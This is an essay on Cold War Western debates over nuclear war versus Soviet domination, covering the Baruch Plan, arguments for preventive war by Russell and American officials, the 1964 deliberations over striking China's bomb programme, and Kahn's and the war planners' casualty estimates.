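# Nuclear War or Soviet Domination: The Cold War Debates as a Precedent for Rivalry over Dangerous Technology

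## What choice did people think they faced after 1945?

After 1945, politicians, soldiers, scientists and philosophers in the United States and Western Europe argued over how to avoid both nuclear war and Soviet domination. Soviet domination meant Soviet political control of the West, or of the whole world, whether through conquest, coercion or Western surrender. The argument was hard because reducing the risk of one disaster often seemed to increase the risk of the other. A country without nuclear weapons could not start a nuclear war, but it might be unable to resist a Soviet ultimatum. Threatening to use nuclear weapons might keep a country independent, but it might also lead to nuclear war.

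The debate lasted as long as the Cold War, the rivalry between the American-led and Soviet-led blocs that ended around 1990. But people had taken up its main positions by 1962, in response to particular weapons and crises.

### Weapons and crises, 1945–1962

For four years after American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, had forecast that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. They concluded that only international agreements could bring security after that.

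Their thinking fed into the Baruch Plan. In March 1946 a government committee under Dean Acheson endorsed a scheme, largely the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's, for an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the materials and plants needed to make a bomb. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the drafters left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the elder statesman President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, insisted on adding them. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said that no great power should be able to veto it.

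The two governments also disagreed about who should move first. Under Baruch's terms the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty banning the weapons first and verification (the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement) afterwards, with the veto intact. This would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could inspect anything. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the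 Baruch Plan* recounts.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build his own bomb two weeks after Hiroshima. In November 1946 he agreed to propose special inspection bodies, but he wanted them inside the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up a Soviet bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

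The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, several years sooner than the CIA had thought probable, according to the historian David Holloway in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. Neither side's planners then believed that atomic bombs alone could win a world war. An American military committee had reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. In the war plan that followed, the Allies expected to lose Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back much as they had in 1944–45.

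In 1949 a person could imagine their country losing cities in a nuclear war and still winning. By 1955 hydrogen bombs had made that much harder to believe, though military staffs on both sides went on planning to win. A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite a second, thermonuclear charge. The United States exploded a ten-megaton device in November 1952 and a fifteen-megaton one in 1954, the second more than a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Winston Churchill wrote to President Eisenhower in March 1954 that, from what he had heard, four or five of the new bombs would kill several million people in London. The next year the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, endorsed by Albert Einstein before his death and signed by other leading scientists,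 about the fear that a war with many such bombs would bring "universal death". *Standing against "Universal Death"*, from the National WWII Museum, shows that the manifesto stated openly how uncertain this was.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and showed that it could send a warhead to another continent by missile. Many Americans wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. According to the figures Holloway uses, in 1962 the United States had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and 203 intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet Union had about 3,300 weapons and 36 such missiles.

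The argument was most intense around 1950, 1958 and 1962, when a change in the weapons and a confrontation came close together. The Soviet blockade of Berlin had already alarmed Truman when, in late 1949, he faced both the Soviet bomb and Mao Zedong's victory in China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*. In January 1950 he announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, and he ordered a review of strategy. The review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a secret paper by the official Paul Nitze, who expected Soviet forces to be able to launch a surprise nuclear strike on American territory by 1954 or 1955. People who accepted that forecast could see a reason to fight before then. In June North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval, though not on his orders. Truman and his advisers held Moscow responsible and feared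 that Western Europe might be next, according to Teaching American History's *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security*. Requested funding for the American armed services rose from under $13 billion in the spring of 1950 to over $60 billion in 1951.

By 1958 Americans could foresee Soviet missiles that would reach their own cities, so promising to defend Europe with nuclear weapons meant putting those cities at risk. That November Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, announced that within six months he would sign a treaty with East Germany that would in effect end Western rights in Berlin. Soviet conventional forces around the city were overwhelming. Eisenhower replied that no war in Europe could stay conventional, and Khrushchev dropped his deadline. In Britain, a mass campaign for giving up the bomb had begun earlier in 1958.

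Khrushchev put pressure on the West over Berlin again in 1961, settled for building the Wall, and in 1962 sent missiles to Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of the island on 22 October. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a pledge not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Neither leader wanted a war, but Holloway describes the danger that a miscalculation, an accident or an unauthorised act could have started one anyway.

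### What Soviet domination meant

The fear of domination began with Eastern Europe. Between 1945 and 1948, Communist parties with Soviet backing took control of Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. The Czechoslovak Communists followed in February 1948, taking over from an elected coalition government. That June, Soviet forces cut the roads and railways into West Berlin, and the Western powers supplied the city by air for most of a year. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, although they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. When North Korea invaded the South two years later, officials in Washington saw it as a continuation of the same drive, this time by open force.

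Many of the people watching this remembered the 1930s. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, hoping to satisfy him. Within a year he had occupied Prague and invaded Poland. Many concluded that concessions to an expansionist dictator only bring war later and on worse terms. In 1950 Nitze could treat this as common ground. He wrote that even Europeans tempted by neutrality were aware that "appeasement means defeat".

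Nitze described Soviet domination as rule by a slave state whose leaders demanded inner as well as outward submission and meant to replace other countries' governments and social structures with ones the Kremlin controlled. He warned that if the Soviet Union gained most of Europe and Asia, there might be no coalition left that was strong enough to resist it, and the United States would then have to surrender or fight alone.

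On that reasoning, even small losses mattered enormously. In the words of the National Security Council paper, "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere." The sentence conflates Soviet gains in one place with Soviet control of the West, though a person could easily think such gains likely and Soviet control remote. Not all officials shared Nitze's alarm. By 1953 Eisenhower's administration had concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a general war in the near future, and the Soviet threat kept changing after that.

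### Four policies

A **preventive war** is one that a state starts now because it expects a rival to be more dangerous later. American supporters of preventive war wanted to use their country's lead while it lasted. Others, including Russell for a time, preferred to threaten war unless the rival accepted stated terms, such as international control of atomic energy.

A **pre-emptive strike** is an attack that a state launches because it believes the enemy is about to attack. It responds to a danger thought to be hours or days away, while preventive war responds to one thought to be years away. Nitze rejected preventive war because an atomic attack would probably not make the Kremlin surrender, Soviet armies could still overrun most of Eurasia, and responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home. But he made an exception for an attack that answered a blow "on its way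 or about to be delivered". Eisenhower publicly rejected preventive war in 1954. Both sides nevertheless wanted to be able to pre-empt throughout the 1950s, even though a government acting on poor warning might start the war it feared.

**Deterrence** means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. Eisenhower put it at the centre of American policy in 1953. It depends on the retaliating forces surviving the enemy's attack, and many people assumed that they would. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, attacked that assumption in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He thought that bombers sitting exposed on their bases might tempt an enemy to strike in a crisis. He wrote that to deter an attack, a country needs "a capability to strike second" (quoted in The Defense Post, 2024).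 **Second-strike capability** means having forces that can retaliate even after absorbing a nuclear attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* adds that these forces must be able to survive a well-coordinated surprise attack, since it would be a mistake to count on an incompetent enemy. A government that has such forces can also wait when a warning is doubtful, which weakens the case for pre-emption.

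**Arms control** means agreed or reciprocal limits on weapons, their testing or their use, short of abolition. It was a more modest aim than Baruch's. Talks on surprise attack and on a test ban began in the late 1950s but produced no significant agreement before the Cuban crisis. **Unilateral disarmament** means giving up weapons without requiring the rival to do the same.

| Policy | Disaster it mainly guarded against | Disaster it mainly risked |
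|---|---|---|
| Preventive war, or the threat of it | Soviet domination, and a worse nuclear war later | Nuclear war at once |
| Deterrence | Soviet domination, by making attack or coercion too costly | Nuclear war, if a threat failed or a crisis got out of hand |
| Negotiated arms control | Nuclear war | Soviet domination, if the Soviet Union cheated and gained a decisive lead |
| Unilateral disarmament | Nuclear war | Soviet domination, by threat or by invasion |

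The table is a simplification, because a government could deter and negotiate at the same time, as both superpowers did after 1962. People also disagreed about whether there was a trade-off. Nitze thought that a military build-up would lower both risks, because half-measures "may actually invite war". Supporters of deterrence generally meant it to prevent nuclear war as well as Soviet conquest. Opponents of the bomb could reply that the build-up itself made war likely.

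### Ranking outcomes and choosing policies

People in these debates often did not separate the question of which outcome is worse, nuclear war or Soviet domination, from the question of which policy is better, given the chance of each outcome under that policy. The slogan "better red than dead" is an answer only to the first question.

Someone who thinks nuclear war worse than Soviet domination may still have reason to choose the policy with the higher risk of war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that policy A has a 10% chance of war and a 1% chance of domination, while policy B has a 1% chance of war and a 40% chance of domination. If this person thinks war three times as bad as domination, we can count domination as a loss of 1 and war as a loss of 3. The expected loss is then 0.10 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.31 under A, and 0.01 × 3 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.43 under B. They should choose A, even though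 war is ten times as likely under it. They would switch to B only if they thought war more than about 4.3 times as bad as domination.

If their values stay the same but the chance of domination under B is 10% instead of 40%, the expected loss under B falls to 0.13, and B is clearly the better choice. So two people could agree about which disaster was worse and still disagree about policy, because one expected the Soviet Union to exploit Western weakness and the other did not. Even someone who would rather have died than live under Soviet rule could favour disarmament if they thought the Russians would never invade.

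The real choice was less clear than this arithmetic suggests. A nuclear war might also end in Soviet domination, which Nitze expected for much of Europe if the United States attacked first. "Nuclear war" also covered everything from the campaigns that planners imagined in 1949 to human extinction, so someone who ranked the two outcomes in 1948 might have ranked them differently after the hydrogen bomb. And nobody could replace the invented probabilities with real ones, because two nuclear-armed powers had never fought a war and there were no past cases from which to estimate how often such a rivalry ended in catastrophe.

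## Why did some argue for attacking the Soviet Union first?

Some people thought that once the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a nuclear war with it would come sooner or later, and they were confident enough in that prediction to act on it.

The argument for preventive war, or for threatening it, had four premises: the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb; once both sides had it, a war between them was likely; that war would do far more harm than one fought while only one side had bombs; and there was no acceptable way out, because Soviet rule was intolerable and the Soviet Union would not give up its bomb project unless forced to. The philosopher Lackey (1984) finds this reasoning in Bertrand Russell's articles of 1945–48 in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*. He calls it utilitarian, meaning that it judges a policy by the total harm that results. People who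 hated war could accept the argument because it favored the smaller of two wars.

### The arithmetic

Suppose, again using invented numbers, that a war now would kill 10 million people and a later war would kill 200 million. If the chance of the later war is p, waiting leads to p × 200 million expected deaths, while fighting now leads to 10 million. The two are equal when p is 10/200, or 5%, so by this calculation anyone who put the chance of a later war above 5% should have wanted to fight now. Many people put it far higher. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, notes that Russell once put the chances of war at six to four. At 60%, waiting would lead to an expected 120 million deaths, twelve times as many as fighting now.

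But the calculation assumes that the first war prevents the second. If Russia rebuilt or another country got the bomb, leaving a 10% chance of the larger war, fighting now would lead to 10 + 0.10 × 200 = 30 million expected deaths, and the break-even chance would rise to 15%. The calculation also treats the first war's death toll as known. If that war spread across Europe and killed 50 million people, and the 10% chance of the larger war remained, the break-even chance would be 35%.

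The probability p is not fixed either. A government that waits can make a later war less likely by negotiating or by building forces that can survive an attack. It can also change its mind next year, which a government that has started a war cannot do. The sum counts only deaths, so it ignores who wins and therefore whether the Soviets come to dominate. It also gives the people a government kills the same weight as the people it fails to save.

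Threatening war looks much less deadly than starting one. If there were an 80% chance that the Soviet Union would give way, and the West would attack only if it refused, the expected toll would be 0.20 × 10 million = 2 million deaths. The break-even chance of a later war would then be only 1%. This argument depends on the Soviet Union being likely to yield, and much of the later dispute over Russell is about whether he had reason to believe it was.

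### Russell's ultimatum

Russell understood the first premise better than most. In the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, he predicted that the Russians would have an atomic bomb within a few years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was saying they would not have one before 1965, if ever.

In a letter of 1 September 1945, quoted in Perkins (1994), *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years, leading to an American world empire, could save the world. He added that he "should not dream of advocating" it. Seven weeks later he published "Humanity's Last Chance" in *Cavalcade*, a popular British magazine. He proposed a confederation of nations strong enough to keep the peace, and said the Soviet Union would have to join it. If the Soviet Union still refused after time to think, war would be justified, and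 "a casus belli would not be difficult to find." He preferred "all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to universal domination by a government as evil as the Nazis'.

The article set limits on when the confederation could fight. The opposing state had to have refused to join despite peaceful persuasion, and the war had to be winnable without exhausting the victors. The confederation had to be democratic and aim for a system that made wars less likely. Lackey complained that Russell never listed his conditions for a justified war, but Perkins found them in the text.

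Russell repeated the proposal for more than two years. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a powerful alliance could invite Russia to join and say that otherwise "we shall go to war with you." He was inclined to think Russia would accept. If it did not, he thought the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government, provided the war came soon.

Russell became less hopeful in 1948, after the Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet resistance to the Baruch Plan. In March he still wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war but did not say whether he thought the threat would work. In May he wrote to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war," in a letter that stayed private until 1954. In November, answering a question at Westminster School in London, he said that if Russia's aggressive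 policy continued there were three possibilities: war before Russia had the bomb, a much worse war afterwards, or submission. He called submission unthinkable and said the choice between the other two was clear to him.

That spring Russell had also ranked the possible outcomes in the magazine *Horizon*. He put an agreement to divide the world into two zones first, then an early war that America won, then a war that Russia won, and last a war that nobody won, after which both sides would prepare for another. He thought such an agreement unlikely because he did not believe the Soviet leaders were sincere when they spoke of coexistence.

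### Did he advocate preventive war?

Perkins separates three positions that critics had treated as one: calling for war outright; calling for war unless the Soviet Union accepts terms, while expecting it to accept; and making the same demand while expecting it to refuse. Perkins argues that Russell took the second position in public from 1945 to 1947, took the third only in the Marseille letter, and never took the first. Perkins thinks people who expect the threat to work are less blameworthy because they do not expect to cause a war.

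Blitz goes further and says that Russell did not publicly advocate preventive war at all, only a conditional threat of war meant to avoid fighting. Blitz compares him to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession, as opposed to a prosecutor who wants the sentence imposed. He contrasts Russell with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly said of the Soviet Union: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Nothing the Soviet Union could do would have satisfied von Neumann. The quotation is second-hand, from an article in *Life* magazine published after his death.

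Lackey thinks these distinctions matter little because Russell's ultimatum required the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty. With a demand that extreme, he argues, the difference between a conditional and an unconditional call for war "virtually dissolves". Perkins replies that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have kept its socialist system.

Lackey and Perkins disagree about intentions. In *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, Lackey (1996) imagines a killer who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress. Lackey argues that the killer is no less wicked for thinking such a meeting unlikely. He should be judged by the act he is ready to commit and the real chance that he will commit it, so believing the odds are low does not excuse him if he has not checked them. In *Response to Lackey on "Conditional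 Preventive War"*, Perkins (1996) imagines another killer who makes the same resolution but thinks the meeting 95% likely. Perkins argues that this killer is surely worse, because he is willing to do what he fully expects to end in murder. Perkins adds that a fairer comparison would be with someone who accepts a slight risk of committing a murder to prevent a nearly certain massacre.

Russell's later statements support Lackey on one point. In 1959 John Freeman asked him on the BBC whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," he said. He explained that he had expected the Russians to give way but would have been prepared to fight, because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." He had spent years denying the charge. Perkins and Blitz argue that the early denials were largely accurate, because Russell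 was denying that he had called for immediate war. They think his later admissions muddled the record. Perkins speculates that Russell also wanted to draw attention away from the Marseille letter.

Perkins and Blitz are right about what Russell publicly said. But if a government had adopted his policy, the result would have depended on Stalin, and Russell knew little about how Stalin would respond. Perkins thinks Russell's optimism was reasonable, since the war had devastated the Soviet Union, its army was demobilising and it had no bomb. But Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up a Soviet bomb. The American diplomat George Kennan also warned in 1947 that open threats could leave the Kremlin unable to yield, even if it saw that yielding was sensible. Blitz defends Russell but considers it a weakness that Russell never answered Kennan. If Stalin had refused, the West would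 have had to start the war it had threatened or show that it had been bluffing.

Russell's views changed again once both sides had hydrogen bombs, and he later campaigned for disarmament. R. V. Jones, who had worked in British scientific intelligence, wrote in a letter to *The Spectator* that Russell changed his mind only after learning of the Soviet hydrogen bomb (Jones (1996), in *Safety and survival*). Jones was right about how Russell ranked the outcomes, since in March 1950 Russell still preferred war to Soviet control of the whole world. But by then he had stopped proposing an ultimatum, because the West no longer had a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

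### The argument in Washington

American writers and officials made the argument too, often with less emphasis on world government. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), James Burnham, a former Trotskyist turned anti-Communist strategist, argued that a third world war had already begun and that the United States should use its atomic monopoly to build a world order under its leadership.

Some military men wanted to redefine aggression. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a December 1947 report by the board that evaluated the Bikini atomic tests. The board wanted Americans to revise their "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" and to be ready to attack before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, bracketed these passages and sent them to Truman as a political decision. In his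 cover letter, Defense Secretary James Forrestal wrote that the president had a duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack, which in practice meant striking first.

General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force had gone further in a report on the air war against Japan. He argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force is defence. This argument removes the distinction between preventive war and self-defence. It would also have given the Soviet Union a right to attack American bomber bases if its leaders believed the bombers were meant to destroy their country.

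Both sides of the argument became public in the summer of 1950, soon after the Korean War began. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace." The Truman administration disowned the speech. Anderson, who by then headed the Air War College, told an interviewer that if he got the order he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week." The Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

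Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the arguments on both sides. Those who favoured war could argue that America's lead would never be greater, and that a few hundred Soviet bombs would be enough to wreck American industry however many more the United States had. But Anderson's "nests" were evidently bomb factories, and destroying them would leave the bombs the Russians had already made and hidden, probably between ten and sixty. The Red Army would also take Western Europe while the two countries bombed each other.

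It is hard to know how many people agreed with Matthews and Anderson. The strategist Bernard Brodie later wrote that before 1950 preventive war had been a "live issue" for a small but earnest minority. Gentile thinks the idea influenced planners more widely, because under their theory of bombing, whoever struck first had the advantage. But planners could prepare for a war without proposing to start one. One American plan of the period had Allied troops retreating to the Rhine, which only makes sense if the Soviet army was already advancing.

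The idea remained under discussion after Eisenhower became president in January 1953. *Preempt or Prevent*, by the commentator Gilbert, draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb to describe a committee that General James Doolittle chaired that year. The committee recommended giving the Soviet Union a deadline to accept American terms and attacking if it refused. In September, a month after the Soviet thermonuclear test, Eisenhower wrote privately to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He feared that the cost of staying constantly ready for war might eventually drive the United States into either war or dictatorship. If so, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war at the best moment. He did not propose an attack, but he was the only person who could have ordered one.

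### Could the United States have won cheaply?

The third premise, that a war fought now would be short and one-sided, was wrong for the years when Russell relied on it. Lackey gives the size of the American stockpile, which the government kept secret at the time:

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | no more than 50 |

The Air Force might not have been able to deliver even these. In 1947 exercises, nearly half of the American strategic bomber force failed to take off. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, which Lackey dates to 1948, no bomber completed its mission as planned.

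According to Lackey, even a hundred accurately placed bombs would not have stopped the Red Army from moving west. The military committee that studied attacks on seventy Soviet cities in 1949 expected them to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but thought they might also confirm Soviet propaganda and make the population more willing to fight. Lackey concludes that a preventive war in 1948 would have killed large numbers of Russian civilians and left Stalin occupying all of continental Western Europe. Russell had wanted to fight to avoid Soviet domination, but his policy would probably have brought it to much of the West. Lackey suspects that the ultimatum alone might have prompted the Red Army to advance.

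Russell had no way of knowing the stockpile figures, but he could have recognized that he lacked them. When an audience member at Westminster School asked why he expected a quick victory, he said that "some people who knew" had told him so.

In 1945–48 the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs but too few of them to use it decisively. By June 1950 it had nearly three hundred, and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to Soviet targets. But the Soviet Union now had some bombs too, although it could get them to American cities only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling bombs into harbours by ship. Its army could also still reach the English Channel.

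### Why the government refused

When Nitze rejected preventive war in NSC 68, he thought war considerably more likely than he had the previous autumn, according to *America's Cold Warrior*. Besides his military objections, he expected that many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that a preventive war was just, and that Soviet forces occupying Western Europe would kill their most articulate opponents. He thought it would then be hard to build a decent international order, and that military victory would do little to settle the contest of ideas.

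Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the US Defense Department's reading room, gives moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly. It adds that officials who accepted Kennan's view that Stalin was much more cautious than Hitler had less reason to expect war.

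The question stayed open for about a decade, the period covered by Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990). In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that worry about America's shrinking lead was widespread in the government and influenced policy well beyond open talk of preventive war. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union still had few ways of delivering its own to American territory, so some officers saw that the military objections to attacking first were weaker than they had been in 1948. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the Army, protested that this went against the country's founding principles.

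Eisenhower had come to doubt that victory would be worth having. In June 1954 he asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. The National Security Council's planning board (1954) drafted a new basic policy for discussion that December. The version Eisenhower approved in January 1955 rejected preventive war and acts intended to provoke a war.

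It is difficult to say how much of the government's refusal to attack first was due to conscience and how much to calculation. The government kept refusing even as the chances of success improved, which suggests that the moral objection mattered. But Western Europe remained exposed to Soviet attack throughout, so no president ever had to decide whether to start a war that he expected to win with few losses.

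### China, 1963–64

Some made the same argument again when China was about to test a bomb. By then the United States had an enormous nuclear arsenal and China had none, so the military objections were much weaker. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the episode from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would dominate Asia and take greater risks. Mao had spoken as though his country could survive a nuclear war, and American officials also worried that India and other countries would want bombs of their own. The officials considered air strikes, sabotage, and raids by Nationalist commandos from Taiwan. They also considered acting with Moscow, since China and the Soviet Union had fallen out. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear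 tests in the atmosphere, to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev was not interested.

After Kennedy's death, Robert Johnson of the State Department's planning staff examined each premise. He doubted that a few Chinese bombs would change the balance of power much, because using them would expose China to overwhelming retaliation. A strike might miss installations that the Americans had not found, and even a successful one would only delay the programme. An unprovoked attack would also do serious political damage. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They left open the possibility of acting if the United States and China were already fighting, and of approaching Moscow again. Ten days later the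 Soviet ambassador in Washington made clear that his government took a Chinese bomb for granted.

China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant they had not thought was ready. Strikes planned on their estimates could therefore have missed the most important part of the programme.

China announced on the day of the test that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and it did not threaten its neighbours with them in the way Kennedy had feared. In 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear installations. The Americans discouraged the idea, and in 1972 President Nixon went to Beijing to improve relations with Mao. The fear that the bomb would spread was better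 founded. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, tested a nuclear device in 1974.

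## How many deaths did strategists think resistance was worth?

Advocates of preventive war compared the deaths in one war with the deaths in another. Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND, asked for a number of its own people that a country would accept losing rather than give way. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies, according to John Wohlstetter's compendium *Herman Kahn* (2010).

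### Kahn's table

Kahn thought that people who pictured nuclear war as the end of everything had stopped telling bad outcomes from worse ones. He listed seven "tragic but distinguishable postwar states" for the United States:

| American deaths | Years until the economy recovers |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
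| 160 million | 100 |

The table came with the question of whether the survivors would envy the dead. Kahn thought they would not. He expected much more human tragedy after the war than before it, but believed that most survivors and their descendants could still lead normal and happy lives.

Kahn's confidence came partly from a RAND study, which he described to Congress in a statement printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959). About twenty people worked on it for an average of four months each. They concluded that a nuclear war would be a "limited catastrophe" if the country prepared for it, and that the economy could return to half its prewar level within a year and recover fully in five to fifteen. Kahn proposed a $500 million programme of radiation meters, makeshift fallout shelters, evacuation plans and research. He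 thought some inexpensive measures might save 20 to 50 million lives.

Kahn's admirers later made stronger claims than he had. The Hoover Institution credits him with showing that civil defence alone reduces casualties "by orders of magnitude". In 1959 Kahn told Congress that moderate civil defence programmes, combined with reasonable military ones, should protect about half the population with high confidence, a quarter with medium confidence and the last quarter with low confidence. He conceded that the uncertainties were "large enough to raise the question of sheer survival".

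In every row of the table, the economy needs about one year to recover for each 1.6 to 2.5 million dead, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a finding. The last row assumes that nearly nine-tenths of the population has died, and nobody had observed a modern economy after such a loss. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, published in 1979 by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, called the speed of recovery, and even its possibility, "beyond calculation". A Cato Institute study also argued that analysts had greatly understated the damage to a complex industrial society.

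### The price of defending Europe

America's promise to defend Western Europe now put its own cities at risk, so Kahn asked Americans how many American deaths they would accept to keep it. At first they usually said the country would honour its commitment whatever the consequences. After about fifteen minutes of discussion, most named a figure between 10 and 60 million, with the answers clustered near 60 million, a third of the population. Kahn wrote that no serious person he spoke to thought any American action justified if more than half the population would die in return.

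Kahn's figures came from conversations, not a survey, and he did not report how many people he had asked or how he had chosen them. People can also name a figure in conversation that they would never accept in a crisis. But Kahn was more interested in what Soviet leaders would believe Americans would accept than in what Americans ought to accept.

Kahn's *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960) separates deterring a direct attack on the United States from deterring extreme provocations elsewhere, such as an invasion of Western Europe. A threat to start a nuclear war over Europe is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for the destruction of American cities, because the United States would still have its cities to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Americans would accept 60 million deaths to defend Europe and that Soviet retaliation would kill 100 million. Soviet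 leaders could then expect the United States to back down, but they could no longer be sure of it if evacuation and shelters cut the deaths to 30 million.

Kahn warned that without such preparations, the United States would in effect have signed a non-aggression treaty with the Soviet Union, with almost 200 million American hostages to guarantee it. But a government would also empty its cities just before striking first, so evacuating them in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. Kahn himself warned against forces that looked "trigger-happy", because they might provoke a pre-emptive strike.

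### What the war plans implied

Kahn asked only about American deaths. The first unified American plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP-62), would have killed far more people in other countries. It came into force in 1961 and would have sent bombers and missiles against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe.

In a September 1961 memorandum, now declassified, Carl Kaysen, an aide to President Kennedy, set out the official estimates of Soviet deaths in an American nuclear attack. The forces on alert would kill 37 percent of the population of roughly 218 million, or about 80 million people. The full force would kill 54 percent, or about 118 million. Kaysen thought these figures were too low because they covered only the first 72 hours. He asked whether a nuclear attack on this scale would be a sensible next step after NATO had beaten back a small attack across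 the German border.

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who was advising the Defense Department, gave much larger totals in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). He recalled drafting a question, which the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the spring of 1961, about how many people their plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. The reply was a graph showing 275 million deaths at once, rising to 325 million after six months. A second reply added about 100 million in Eastern Europe, perhaps another 100 million from fallout in allied Western Europe, and 100 million in neutral countries near the Soviet bloc. By these estimates, American weapons alone would have killed about 600 million people, a fifth of everyone then alive, and Soviet retaliation would have added to that total.

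Kaysen's figures and Ellsberg's can both be right, because Ellsberg included China and counted deaths over six months, and most of his additional victims lived outside the Soviet Union. But Kaysen's memorandum survives, while historians have had to rely on Ellsberg's memory for the figure of 600 million.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, at first tried to limit deaths in a nuclear war by sparing cities. In May 1962 he told NATO ministers in Athens that a war in 1966 might kill 75 million Americans and 115 million Europeans if the Soviet Union attacked cities as well as military targets. If both sides attacked only military targets, he estimated that 25 million Americans and somewhat fewer Europeans would die. The figures did not reassure the allies. Deborah Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power*, describes Europeans who loudly called on America to show it was willing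 to use nuclear weapons while privately dreading nuclear war.

From about 1964 McNamara used another standard, **assured destruction**, meaning the damage that American forces could be certain to inflict even after a Soviet surprise attack. While Kahn had asked what losses Americans would bear, McNamara had to judge what losses would deter Soviet leaders. In 1965 he proposed that destroying a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and two-thirds of industry would be enough. By 1968 he had lowered this to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry.

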